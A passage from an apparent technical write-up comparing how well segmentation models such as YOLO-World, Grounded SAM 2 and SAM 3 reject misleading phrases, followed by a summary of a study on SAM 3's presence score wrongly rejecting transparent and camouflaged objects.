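| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 checking | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 |

Nearly all of SAM 3's false acceptances were masks on the edited object itself. Grounded SAM 2 drew good masks for the correct phrases but also accepted almost every misleading one, so a good mask doesn't show that a system understood the phrase. The figures for materials may be somewhat harsh, because many people would call a crystal dove a dove, and the test often depends on noticing a word such as "living" or "real". Adding GPT-5.5 more than halved the errors on materials but slightly increased those on surroundings.

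*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) found that SAM 3 can also make the opposite mistake, with its presence score rejecting things that are plainly there. On one set of photographs of transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted "glass" in 93% of the images and "see-through object" in 1%. Yet the map it had computed before applying the presence score was nearly as accurate for "see-through object", with an IoU of 0.840 against 0.878 for "glass". On photographs of camouflaged animals, it accepted the animal's name 67% of the time and "camouflaged animal" 6%.

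Forcing the presence score to 1 recovers many of these objects, but Wu and colleagues note that the model can then no longer return "none". They train a separate component to decide whether a concept is present, using images checked to lack it, and keep that training from changing the maps. Someone using SAM 3 itself to check a caption should try the plain noun before concluding that the model that wrote the caption invented the object.
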